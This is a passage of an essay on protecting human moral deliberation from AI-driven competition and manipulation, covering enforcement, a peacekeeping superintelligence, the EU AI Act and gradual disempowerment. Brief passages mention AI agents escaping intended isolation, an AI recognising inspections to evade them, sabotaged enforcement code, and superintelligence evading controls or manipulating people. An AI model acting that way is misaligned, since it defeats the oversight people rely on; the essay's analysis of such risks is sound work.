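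Like war and trade, this kind of contest exposes factual mistakes better than moral ones. It also can't be entirely separate from deliberation, because if residents leave whenever a country's leaders ask something difficult of them, the leaders will learn to avoid difficult conclusions. And if AI makes the forecasts, a good record will show only that the community owns a good AI, so people would have to make at least some forecasts without its help.

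Christiano also suggests temporarily restricting what people may do with their resources, and relaxing the restrictions once people have shown a reasonably high level of competence. Charlie could live comfortably and argue about whatever he liked, but he couldn't build a new kind of AI until he had shown that he could do it safely. He would lose little if the restriction really was temporary. The test would be harder to design for a whole community with strange beliefs, because the examiners might mistake disagreement with their own views for incompetence. They would be relying on their own habits of reasoning, which could also have drifted.

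## Who could enforce the protection?

To keep Charlie from building a new AI, someone has to find out what he is doing and be strong enough to stop him. The other protections need enforcement too. Alice can screen her messages and join an enclave, but she can't make Bob keep a promise, and he might break it where she can't see.

### What people would have to promise

Alice needs at least four promises. Outsiders must promise not to attack the deliberators, manipulate them, or make irreversible moves while they are still thinking, and the deliberators must promise not to secretly use AI that their community has ruled out.

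| Breach | Who could notice it | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The deliberators' AI and their neighbours, though perhaps too late to stop it or without knowing who did it | A rival who wants their resources or fears what they will decide |
| Manipulation | A screening AI, or someone who compares many conversations; the victim may be the last to know | Anyone who wants to direct their wealth or votes |
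| Irreversible move | Anyone with a telescope, if it is a launch; perhaps nobody, if it is an instruction to a computer | Whoever moves first |
| Secret use of AI | Other members, or whoever supplies power and equipment | A member who wants to win an argument or finish work sooner |

Punishing people afterwards is enough for some breaches. If Bob's AI wrecks one of Alice's factories, a court can make him pay for another. But nobody can recall a ship that has left for another galaxy with fixed orders. An enforcer has to stop it before launch, which means watching everyone who might be preparing one.

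A member who secretly uses AI may do less damage, but secret use is hard to prevent. In an enclave of 1,000 people, if each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. The community should probably assume that some members cheat and avoid letting any one person's arguments decide too much.

A breach may also happen without anyone planning it. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems even though developers had meant to keep them isolated. Enforcers would therefore have to watch what AIs do as well as what their owners tell them to do.

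### Three ways to stop a race

Competition can change the world in ways that hardly anyone wants. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over it, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone ended up living as farmers, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

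Assadi calls a future that competition shapes in this way an "evolutionary future". He considers three conditions that could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among many states or groups, and a strong defensive advantage, which would let people ignore their competitors safely. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

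For example, someone might give a world government a 20 per cent chance, strong coordination a 30 per cent chance without one, and a strong defensive advantage a 30 per cent chance without either. She should then put the chance of an evolutionary future at 39 per cent or more (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7), assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of its AIs. These numbers are invented, and Assadi doesn't offer his own. He concludes that people should dismiss the danger only if they are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

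Even then, Alice's enclave might not be safe. A world government could forbid attacks, stop ships from leaving, and search homes for forbidden AI. But to prevent manipulation, it would have to decide which kinds of influence were legitimate, and it would have its own reasons for wanting deliberators to reach conclusions that suited it. If it also supplied everyone's screening AI, anyone who corrupted that one system could mislead the whole world.

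A bad world government might also be unusually stable. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that the rulers of a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to compare it with. The state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even help it survive.

Coordination avoids putting one government in charge of everyone. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, which was probably easier because a fisher who found someone else in his spot would know at once that he had been cheated. A treaty against attacking enclaves could work similarly, but a treaty against manipulation would be harder to police because the victims might never complain.

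States also have trouble binding themselves to agreements. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 per cent of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand more. The enclave would face the same problem whenever a neighbour's AI improved.

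Each country could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the agreement. This might deter small breaches, but hardly any deposit would be large enough to deter someone who expected to gain a galaxy. Rivals could also work together to build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce the agreement without further orders.

Assadi warns that one side might secretly sabotage such a machine, and cites a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament. Contestants had to write code that seemed to identify nuclear weapons honestly but accepted some fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling fake weapons. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. If Alice and Bob built a screening AI together, either might hide a similar flaw in it.

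Controls on computer chips could make some promises easier to check. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that governments could verify and enforce limits on AI through the existing supply chain, because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Chip controls might stop Charlie from training a powerful new system, but they would do little about a small model already on an enclave member's phone.

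The enclave could survive without relying on Bob's promises if it had a strong enough defensive advantage. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, may once have had this kind of advantage. Farmers couldn't displace them until ships could reach them. He also suggests that groups might compete hard until they are safe and only then live by their own values, which is roughly what Alice's AI is trying to let her do.

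But a wall wouldn't stop Bob from claiming the stars outside it, or a member from bringing in a forbidden device. It is also unclear whether defence has the advantage in persuasion, since a screening AI can predict a message's effect more easily than it can judge whether that effect is good.

### A superintelligence that only keeps the peace

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests giving much of the enforcement to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people. The essay, by an alignment researcher, proposes that a leading power or coalition build an ASI whose main job would be to maintain world peace. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which does little more than protect people from violence and theft.

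This machine would leave ordinary crime to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the machine would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone. It would also watch for large-scale bioterrorism, and prevent or inspect attempts to build other superintelligences that might overpower it. As it improved itself, it could allow other AIs to become more capable too.

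The watchman would also stop countries from claiming space too early. In the essay's hypothetical example, England gave the other great powers all of Canada in 1700 in exchange for the Milky Way outside Earth. We would consider that treaty illegitimate today, because those powers didn't speak for future people or understand what they were giving away. The watchman would similarly turn back a country that launched ships to occupy a region of space it had bought cheaply.

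Of the four promises Alice needs, the proposal deals best with attacks and irreversible moves. Each enclave would have to catch any of its own members who used AI. The proposal would prevent some "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion, but one commenter pointed out that it might still have to stop a superintelligence from using propaganda to disrupt another country's culture. Deciding which influence is legitimate would be harder than spotting an invasion, and a slight mistake could lock in a bad rule.

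The essay assumes that people have basically solved alignment and that rival powers can inspect how the AI watchman was trained. It suggests that the United States and China could agree on a written list of the watchman's duties, then check that developers had trained it to follow that list without hidden instructions. The two countries would still have to settle some conflicts before switching it on. For example, China might accept the watchman only if it left China free to invade Taiwan, and the author thinks such an exception might be a sad but necessary compromise.

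Another commenter noted that the threat of war affects what countries accept in negotiations today. If the watchman ruled out war, someone would have to decide what happened when countries failed to agree. On Earth, they might keep their existing property, but unclaimed resources in space have no similar default. The founders might therefore have to settle many of the questions they had hoped to postpone.

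Several commenters worried most about the watchman's power. It would have a monopoly on force and enough surveillance to catch a surprise attack, which one called "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". If someone corrupted the machine, or its builders had made a mistake, nobody else would be strong enough to stop it.

The author hopes to avoid permanent lock-in by letting the world's major powers decide by consensus to amend the watchman's duties or retire it. The rules wouldn't name the United States or China, because they might not matter much in a century. But requiring consensus makes mistakes hard to correct. If five powers each independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a necessary change, all five would support it only about a third of the time. The watchman would block any other attempt to change its aims, so it would also protect a badly designed amendment process.

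Some changes might make the enforcer less dangerous. The essay suggests that an American system and a Chinese system could oversee each other, or that one system could decide on an action, another check that it was allowed and a third carry it out. One commenter suggested that AI inspectors could search for weapons and then erase everything from their memory except their official report, which human inspectors can't do. Another replied that people would have little reason to believe the searches were so limited, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

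### Would a long reflection need a world government?

According to Hanson, preventing irreversible change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war. A nuclear war is an exceptional event, but much irreversible change comes from many small choices that push the same way. Suppose parents, one family at a time, let AI tutors raise their children. After a few decades, there might be no other schools and nobody who knew how to run one. The change would be extremely hard to undo, even though no one had made an irreversible decision. To prevent changes like this, someone would have to control much of ordinary life everywhere, and Hanson thinks this would deserve the name "world government".

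He also sees a real possibility that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, which would lock in a way of life even though the period was meant to prevent lock-in.

Other critics argue that a long reflection would mean stagnation. If a ban on settling space eventually ended economic growth, people could become richer only at one another's expense, and might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. People might also refuse to wait a thousand years for a treatment for ageing while others debated whether an ageless society would be good. MacAskill has suggested international limits on each country's population, so that no culture can conquer the rest. To enforce these limits, someone might have to turn away migrants or restrict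 births.

Defenders reply that the reflection could allow many changes that would be hard to reverse, as long as they were reversible in principle. A critic answers that almost anything short of extinction is reversible if people are willing to devote enough resources to it. If so, someone has to decide which changes would take too much to reverse, and whoever decides will have a lot of power over everyone else. The defenders' rule is much clearer for a ship leaving the galaxy than for a change in how parents raise their children.

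Defenders also point out that for most of history people lived with very little technological change, and that many still resist it. One defender imagines a less ambitious version, in which governments delay transformative AI for decades while medicine and the fight against poverty continue to advance. Others argue that even a rather oppressive reflection would be better than extinction or a future that hardly anyone values. This argument justifies accepting some risk of tyranny only if the reflection would make those outcomes less likely.

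Decoupling largely avoids the charge of stagnation because AIs keep the economy growing while people think. But it also leaves the AIs free to cause the gradual changes that worry Hanson. Christiano expects strong global coordination before people settle space, so even his approach would probably require more cooperation between states than exists today.

### Choices that come too early

Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the plan is circular. Humanity is supposed to remove the greatest risks before the reflection begins. But to remove the risk of nuclear war, people might need a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the kind of question the reflection should answer. People might also have to enhance their minds in order to reflect well, before they had worked out whether enhancement was desirable.

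Stocker also thinks someone would be tempted to end the reflection early. The first group to explore the galaxy would have a selfish reason to leave if it stood to gain more than it would lose by cutting the deliberation short. Everyone else would know this and have even less reason to wait. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold such a reflection together.

This is a strong objection to a very long pause. Suppose each of ten powers has an independent one in a thousand chance of breaking the pause in any year. The pause then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and a less than one in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. The ten years or more that Christiano imagined would be far easier to protect than the 10,000 that MacAskill once suggested.

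Stocker overstates his case when he says the chance of completing the reflection would fall to zero. Waiting can be everyone's best choice if they expect the others to wait and would gain little by leaving early. An agreement that divided space regardless of who arrived first would make leaving early less attractive. People would still need to trust the agreement, and they might have to negotiate it before they had thought carefully about how space should be used.

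Stocker considers whether powerful computers could finish the reflection in a few days, before anyone had time to disrupt it. He objects that people might make the same irreversible mistakes while building the computers. This is a good objection to waiting for perfect safety before thinking about values, but people could start deliberating now and prefer safety measures they can undo. For example, a treaty that expires after twenty years commits them to much less than a permanent world government, even if both change the course of history.

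### Limits on binding commitments

Christiano favours limits on binding commitments, which are narrower than a ban on all irreversible change. He calls these limits "paternalistic" because they would sometimes stop people from doing what they currently want. He thinks totalitarian governments, which people often associate with lock-in, account for only a small part of the danger.

He doesn't describe the restrictions in detail. One version might let Alice tell her AI to save her fortune for settling space, but not let her tell it to ignore her if she later changes her mind. Courts can already refuse to enforce some contracts, such as one in which a person sells herself into slavery. But an AI could follow Alice's instruction to ignore her without going to court, so the law would have to apply to the AI and its developer.

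Checking whether an AI lets people cancel its instructions would be easier than checking whether it manipulates them. An inspector could give the AI a permanent instruction, try to cancel it the next day, and see whether the AI accepted the cancellation. Nobody would have to decide whether settling space was a good idea. The test might miss an AI that recognised inspections, and it wouldn't cover a system that Bob had built in secret.

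Some binding commitments protect deliberation. Bob's early promise to respect Alice if he wins does little for her if he can cancel it after winning, and a treaty bot is useful only if its owners can't order it to stop. The law would therefore have to allow commitments that protect other people's choices while limiting those that remove a person's own chance to reconsider. Alice might also have a good reason to bind herself, for instance if she expects Bob to manipulate her. A commitment that lapsed after ten years would give her some protection without binding her for life.

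### What European law already forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide, explains that the ban applies only if several conditions all hold. Together with the summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it gives these tests:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
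- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission first proposed banning only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The report also explains that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This is useful when a company trains a chatbot to please its users and the chatbot learns to mislead them.

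If someone sued Bob over his two-year campaign to make Alice launch her ships, a court would have to decide whether she would have launched them anyway. Experiments can show that an AI persuades more people than a human does, but they usually can't identify which people would have changed their minds without the AI. The ban also targets distorted behaviour, so it may not help if Alice's values change gradually and she doesn't act on them for years.

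The harm test is even harder to apply. If Bob's AI tricks Alice into giving away her house, she has clearly lost something. But if it persuades her to spend her fortune on settling space, a court may have to decide whether that was bad for her, and by then she will say it was the best decision she ever made. The court's ruling would depend partly on the same question she and Bob were deliberating about.

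Newer bans in Article 5 are easier to apply because they concern recognisable images. Since 2 December 2026, they have covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider can break the law if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and its system lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for persuasion could require companies to test their chatbots for manipulative tactics and fix what they find. Regulators could then act without proving what changed a particular person's mind, though they would still need a good definition of manipulation.

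The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Suppose a company keeps whatever it gains and pays 7 per cent of its turnover each time it is caught. Manipulation worth 1 per cent of turnover is then unprofitable if the chance of being caught is above one in seven. Manipulation worth 10 per cent is profitable even if the company is certain to be caught, so someone hoping to redirect a fortune like Alice's might regard the fine as a business expense.

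The manipulation ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Mondaq, *AI Act Implementation*), but it seems that no fines under it had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Most enforcement so far has concerned makers of general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to evaluate these models, restrict their market access, and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

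The Commission's AI Office first used its powers on 29 August, when it sent companies legally binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests asked about safety, security and monitoring, and that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. None of this shows how a court would treat a case like Alice's.

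Since August 2026, another rule has required AI systems that interact with people to tell them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This may help people protect themselves. For example, Alice's screening AI could treat an honestly labelled message with more care. But a label doesn't limit how much an AI says or how fast, which seemed to be the AI's main advantage over the debaters.

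Any such law depends on a state that can make people and machines obey it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all assume this, but a superintelligence might evade its controls or manipulate people into doing what it wants. The AI Act also has exceptions, including one for national security, and DLA Piper notes that they apply to the bans in Article 5. A government that used AI to manipulate a foreign enclave might therefore claim to be exempt from the ban.

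## Would the protected deliberators become a privileged class?

A government that manipulated foreigners while shielding its own citizens would let only some people think undisturbed. Other protections could become just as exclusive, because an enclave has a limited number of places and good screening AI costs money. People without protection would still have to live with whatever the protected people decided about the stars.

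Deliberators could hold two privileges, protection from manipulation and competition while they think, and the power to have AIs carry out their conclusions. People can have protection or power without the other. A monk is protected, but nobody outside the monastery has to obey him, while a dictator surrounded by flatterers has power but is still exposed to manipulation. Sequestered jurors have a little of both, but only for one case and a few weeks.

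If everyone is protected, people will mostly ask what the protection costs and whether it works as well for the poor as for the rich. When only a few are protected and their verdict binds everyone else, people will also ask who chose them and how to remove them. Alice's enclave might live far more peacefully than its neighbours and do them no harm as long as it only gives advice, but it becomes a government once the machines that divide up space carry out its decisions.

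### Who loses from decoupling

Christiano admits that any way of decoupling deliberation from competition will probably benefit some people at others' expense, and he expects political conflict over it. Much of that conflict would be over persuasion, because many versions of decoupling would leave less room for buying advertisements or shouting people down. That would hurt people with large advertising budgets and people whose positions sound best in a shouting match. Christiano expects that they may use these advantages to prevent decoupling while they still can.

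Some people disadvantaged by the filters would have a fair complaint. A poor people's movement may have little except a loud, simple slogan. If the filters favour calm, well-documented arguments, its members may suspect that the filters' designers wanted to silence them.

If decoupling works perfectly and everyone's AI competes equally well, people will also finish with roughly the shares of wealth they began with. Suppose Alice and Bob each own 45 per cent of everything, and a billion other people split the remaining 10 per cent equally. After fifty years of undisturbed thought, Alice will still control about 4.5 billion times as much as any of those people, however wise they have become.

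### The price of a shield

An AI that screens messages has to be about as capable as the AI that writes them, so people who can afford less computing power will be easier to manipulate. Protection could widen the gap between rich and poor even if everyone paid the same price for it.

Suppose adequate protection costs £10,000 a year and investments grow by 10 per cent a year. Alice has £10 million and her neighbour has £100,000. The neighbour spends her entire return on protection, so her savings never grow. Alice pays the same amount out of a much larger return, and after thirty years she has about £173 million. Her wealth has gone from 100 times her neighbour's to more than 1,700 times. Someone who began with £50,000 would run out of money in the eighth year. He would then have to face Bob's AI unprotected or rely on somebody else who was willing to pay for his protection, who might be Bob.

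Governments could reduce this inequality by giving people money as well as protection. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on how people might lose influence to AI, Davidson suggests that a state could tax AI, share out the money, and require people to invest it and spend only the returns. He also suggests that everyone could have an AI that actively represents their political interests. Giving everyone such an AI would make protection more equal, but the state would have to keep paying for these AIs and choose the supplier honestly.

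### The liberal objection

Goldstein and Salib make a broader objection to plans for a protected period of reflection in *Liberalism Forever*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in August 2026. They argue that markets and democratic government are the best institutions for managing even the far future. They would adapt these institutions to AI instead of designing radically new ones. Their two main examples of misguided alternatives are the long reflection and viatopia.

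MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who can see that they should climb to higher ground even if they don't know where they should end up. A viatopia might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. The long reflection is one proposal for such a state, but MacAskill now thinks it unwise to assume that a viatopia must last long, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly.

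Goldstein and Salib call both ideas "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning they sound liberal in the abstract but might require illiberal measures in practice. Liberal societies tend to grow, and growth brings radical change. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years. To spend those 200 years preparing for such a change, people would have to prevent it in the meantime, perhaps by banning space settlement or the development of AI. If the reflection is compatible with growth, Goldstein and Salib are unsure what it adds, since liberal societies have for centuries debated what is valuable.

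They also consider a superintelligence that completes the whole reflection in an hour. Society could be forced to obey its verdict, which would be illiberal. Or the superintelligence could argue its case in public with no special powers, but then it might fail to convince anyone of its unfamiliar ideals.

Suppose Alice's enclave, a protected group, reopens after thirty years and announces that nobody should ever fill other star systems with people. The members may be right, but outsiders may suspect that someone manipulated the members. If AIs enforce the verdict anyway, a few thousand people will have decided the question for billions.

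The objection to viatopia concerns MacAskill's more precise definition, which requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with good morals that could seize power and end democracy. The coup has a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum, so its expected value is 10 per cent if failure is worth nothing. The liberal strategy of keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45 per cent. It is much better on average, but only the coup could produce a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy follows from MacAskill's view.

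### How a defender could reply

MacAskill defines which societies count as viatopias. Accepting his definition doesn't commit anyone to maximising the chance of reaching one, so a supporter can still prefer 45 per cent to 10. He also defines an outcome to include a society's whole history, so someone can, but need not, hold that a future founded on a dictator's seizure of power could never be near-best. In an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor.

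Decoupling avoids the charge of stagnation and much of the objection about growth, but its defenders still have to explain what protected deliberation adds to ordinary democratic debate. Their best answer is that AI may remove some of the conditions that ordinary debate depends on.

Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because it corrects errors. Voters who don't know which policy is best can still tell that things are going badly and vote the government out. But Bob's AI might convince them that things are going well, and elections can't reverse some decisions, such as sending a ship out of the galaxy.

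Goldstein and Salib also expect people who avoid moral arguments to suffer for it. A visionary who retreats to the desert may die there and leave no followers, while an evangelist who wants followers has to talk to people who might change his mind. If open exchange tends towards truth, these conversations should improve moral views over time. But Alice's AI could feed and defend her in the desert for centuries. This is a reason to worry about enclaves, but it also shows that once everyone has a capable AI, liberal societies can't count on the old pressures to engage with other people's moral arguments. And if AI makes false ideas as persuasive as true ones, open exchange may not tend towards truth.

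Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy needs new protections. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters who agreed with them. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely do what particular people want, or capping AIs' total share. They would probably put many such rules beyond the reach of an ordinary majority, as the US Bill of Rights does with some freedoms. Legislators could protect people from AI manipulation in the same way without giving any group power over the rest.

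### Why a small ruling group is dangerous

The liberal objection is much harder to answer when the deliberators' conclusions bind everyone. Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behavior by whose support they need to stay in power. A leader who needs only a few supporters can buy their support with private gifts. One who needs millions will usually find it cheaper to provide public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads and schools.

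Suppose a ruling council of 1,000 people controls £8.3 trillion, and the world has 8.3 billion people. The council could spend the money on a public good worth £3,000 to each person, or a majority of 501 members could split the money and receive more than £16 billion each. If a majority of the world's population had to approve the decision, splitting the money among themselves would give them only about £2,000 each, so they would do better with the public good. Members of a small council would therefore have to be extraordinarily selfless to govern as well as voters with ordinary motives.

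Liberal institutions could also produce a privileged class. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Goldstein suggested that markets without market failures would maximise social welfare. Ord replied that an efficient market could leave one person with a great outcome and 8 billion in misery, and that a good result might depend on radical redistribution. Goldstein agreed that redistribution was important.

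Voters can redistribute wealth only while they have power over the government. An interview about Forethought's paper *Liberalism Forever* discusses how AI could make autocracy more competitive. With loyal AI officials and soldiers, a ruler would no longer need a coalition of human supporters. A council of deliberators with the same kind of army would be as hard to remove as that ruler.

Wei Dai's comment on the essay gives a reason to choose the deliberators carefully anyway. He thinks the vast majority of people lack the mental ability and philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. But he points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they would probably disagree about who was wise enough to serve. A lottery avoids that dispute because nobody has to judge anyone's wisdom.

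### A thousand seats for 8.3 billion people

Suppose a lottery picks a council of 1,000 people from the whole world to deliberate for ten years. Nobody can buy or inherit a seat, and the council will roughly resemble the world. If 55 per cent of people hold some view, a random thousand will contain a majority for it about 999 times in 1,000. Small groups are more likely to be left out. A people of 8.3 million, a thousandth of the world's population, has a 37 per cent chance of getting no seats.

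The council will be less representative if many people refuse to serve. Suppose 55 per cent of people distrust AI, but only 30 per cent of them would accept a seat, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. The people who distrust AI would then hold about 42 per cent of the seats, despite being a majority of the population.

Rotation replaces all 1,000 members every ten years. Over 60 years, this provides 6,000 places, so someone eligible throughout has about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of serving. Giving everyone a turn in that time would require terms of less than four minutes. Rotation can prevent a hereditary ruling class, and members who will soon return to ordinary life have some reason to be fair, but at any moment a tiny group still makes decisions that nearly everyone else is subject to.

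New members also bring in influence from outside. Suppose the council replaces 100 members each year, and 40 per cent of its members want to settle space immediately. Bob then runs a campaign that raises public support to 60 per cent. If new members have the same views as the public and nobody on the council changes their mind, the council will be evenly split after five years, and 60 per cent will favour immediate settlement after ten. Bob can do this without sending any messages to serving members. He could also promise members good jobs for when they leave.

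A council with shorter terms would be less likely to become a separate class, but it would absorb outside influence faster, so protecting it also requires protecting the public its members come from.

### Letting outsiders check the verdict

The council could publish its reasoning, so that outsiders don't have to take its conclusions on trust. But publishing it while members were still deliberating would help Bob as much as a leak would. The council could instead publish it after the members' term ended but before any verdict took effect. Bob couldn't then use it to influence those members, though he could still use it to prepare for their successors.

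The public could also have a veto. Bob might manipulate voters into using it badly, but the harm would depend on what the veto could block. If it could only stop ships from launching, a mistaken veto would cause some delay. By Christiano's estimate, the loss from that delay would be small, unless a rival got there first. A veto over closing the council would be more dangerous, because it could lead to the endless reflection that Hanson fears. It would be safer to let the public block irreversible steps and to have the council dissolve automatically unless the public voted to renew it.

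A right to leave would protect members from their own community. MacAskill mentions Nozick's idea of many communities that people are free to leave and that can't impose their vision on anyone else, as an example of what viatopia might look like. Someone who left could tell Bob what she had heard, but her leaving wouldn't let any new messages in. But the right would do little for people outside. If the council's AIs had divided up the galaxy, an outsider who disliked the result would have nowhere else to go.

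Giving everyone a shield would avoid creating a protected class. But Bob would then have one too, and he would have the same right as Alice to have his objections heard. People could still screen messages and ban certain tactics, but they couldn't keep Bob out of a deliberation that included everyone.

### Safe but powerless

Deliberators might instead keep their protection but lose their power. In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. Once machines do the work better, companies and governments will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those that resist will be outcompeted. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the same pressure at every level of society, with people who cede more control to AI gaining at the expense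 of those who cede less.

Alice's enclave could then be comfortable and well defended, and reach a wise conclusion after sixty years, but find that the institutions outside no longer responded to anything people decided.

Kulveit and co-authors expect that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Goldstein and Salib reply that this theory of oil states is about money that comes from abroad and that few citizens help collect. If many citizens owned AIs, they could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production. Even if one private company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or take it over. This is a good reply as long as elections still decide who governs, but loyal AI soldiers could make elections matter much less.

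Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power if people solved alignment. AIs could invest for their owners, who would receive the income. He expects power to end up with a small number of these owners, along with business executives and government officials. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

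He also considers how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies could survive fierce competition. At worst, they could stay in a bunker while their AIs fought above ground, and control the resources afterwards. This is very close to what Christiano wants for Alice and Bob. If only a few dozen people could afford decoupling, it would work for them and leave everyone else powerless.

In the comments on Davidson's notes, Kulveit argued that formal control might not mean much even for those few. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in about the thirteenth century, when the monarch had a large say in the taxes and could use the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has very little say. AIs might likewise serve an institution instead of the people who nominally run it. Davidson asked why those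 people wouldn't foresee this and change the AIs' goals.

Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after he tried to overrule Parliament, and James II lost his throne. By this analogy, people would notice a transfer of power to AI and probably fight over it. But the commenter also suggested that writers had sincerely persuaded some kings and aristocrats to give up power, and saw a real danger that AIs could persuade people to do the same.

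Deliberators could also keep their property and still be unable to act on their conclusions. While looking for the best case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagines careful people who own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth. Their AIs preserve that share by competing as well as anyone else's. But if the world votes on how to use the stars, the careful people will be outvoted. They can't fix this by copying their rivals' strategy, because it depends on having more votes.

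One of Kulveit's co-authors says that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI, people might still fail to solve problems that require them to act together. He gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. He isn't certain, and thinks it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

In an interview with Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein argues that handing the most important decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He thinks that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe, and would rather build AIs that people trust to do moral philosophy. Someone who agreed with him might not mind if Alice's enclave had no influence, as long as the AIs in charge reasoned well. But people would first have to judge whether those AIs deserved their trust, and they would need protection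 from manipulation while they did.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out organised opposition. They describe changes that reinforce one another, but not how alarmed people might slow or reverse them. He expects that some of the greatest disruption could come before advanced AI arrives, from people anticipating it. He uses history to illustrate possible mechanisms and doesn't estimate how likely they are. If he is right, people who lose influence may fight to get it back, but they may also turn against a council of protected deliberators before it has decided anything.
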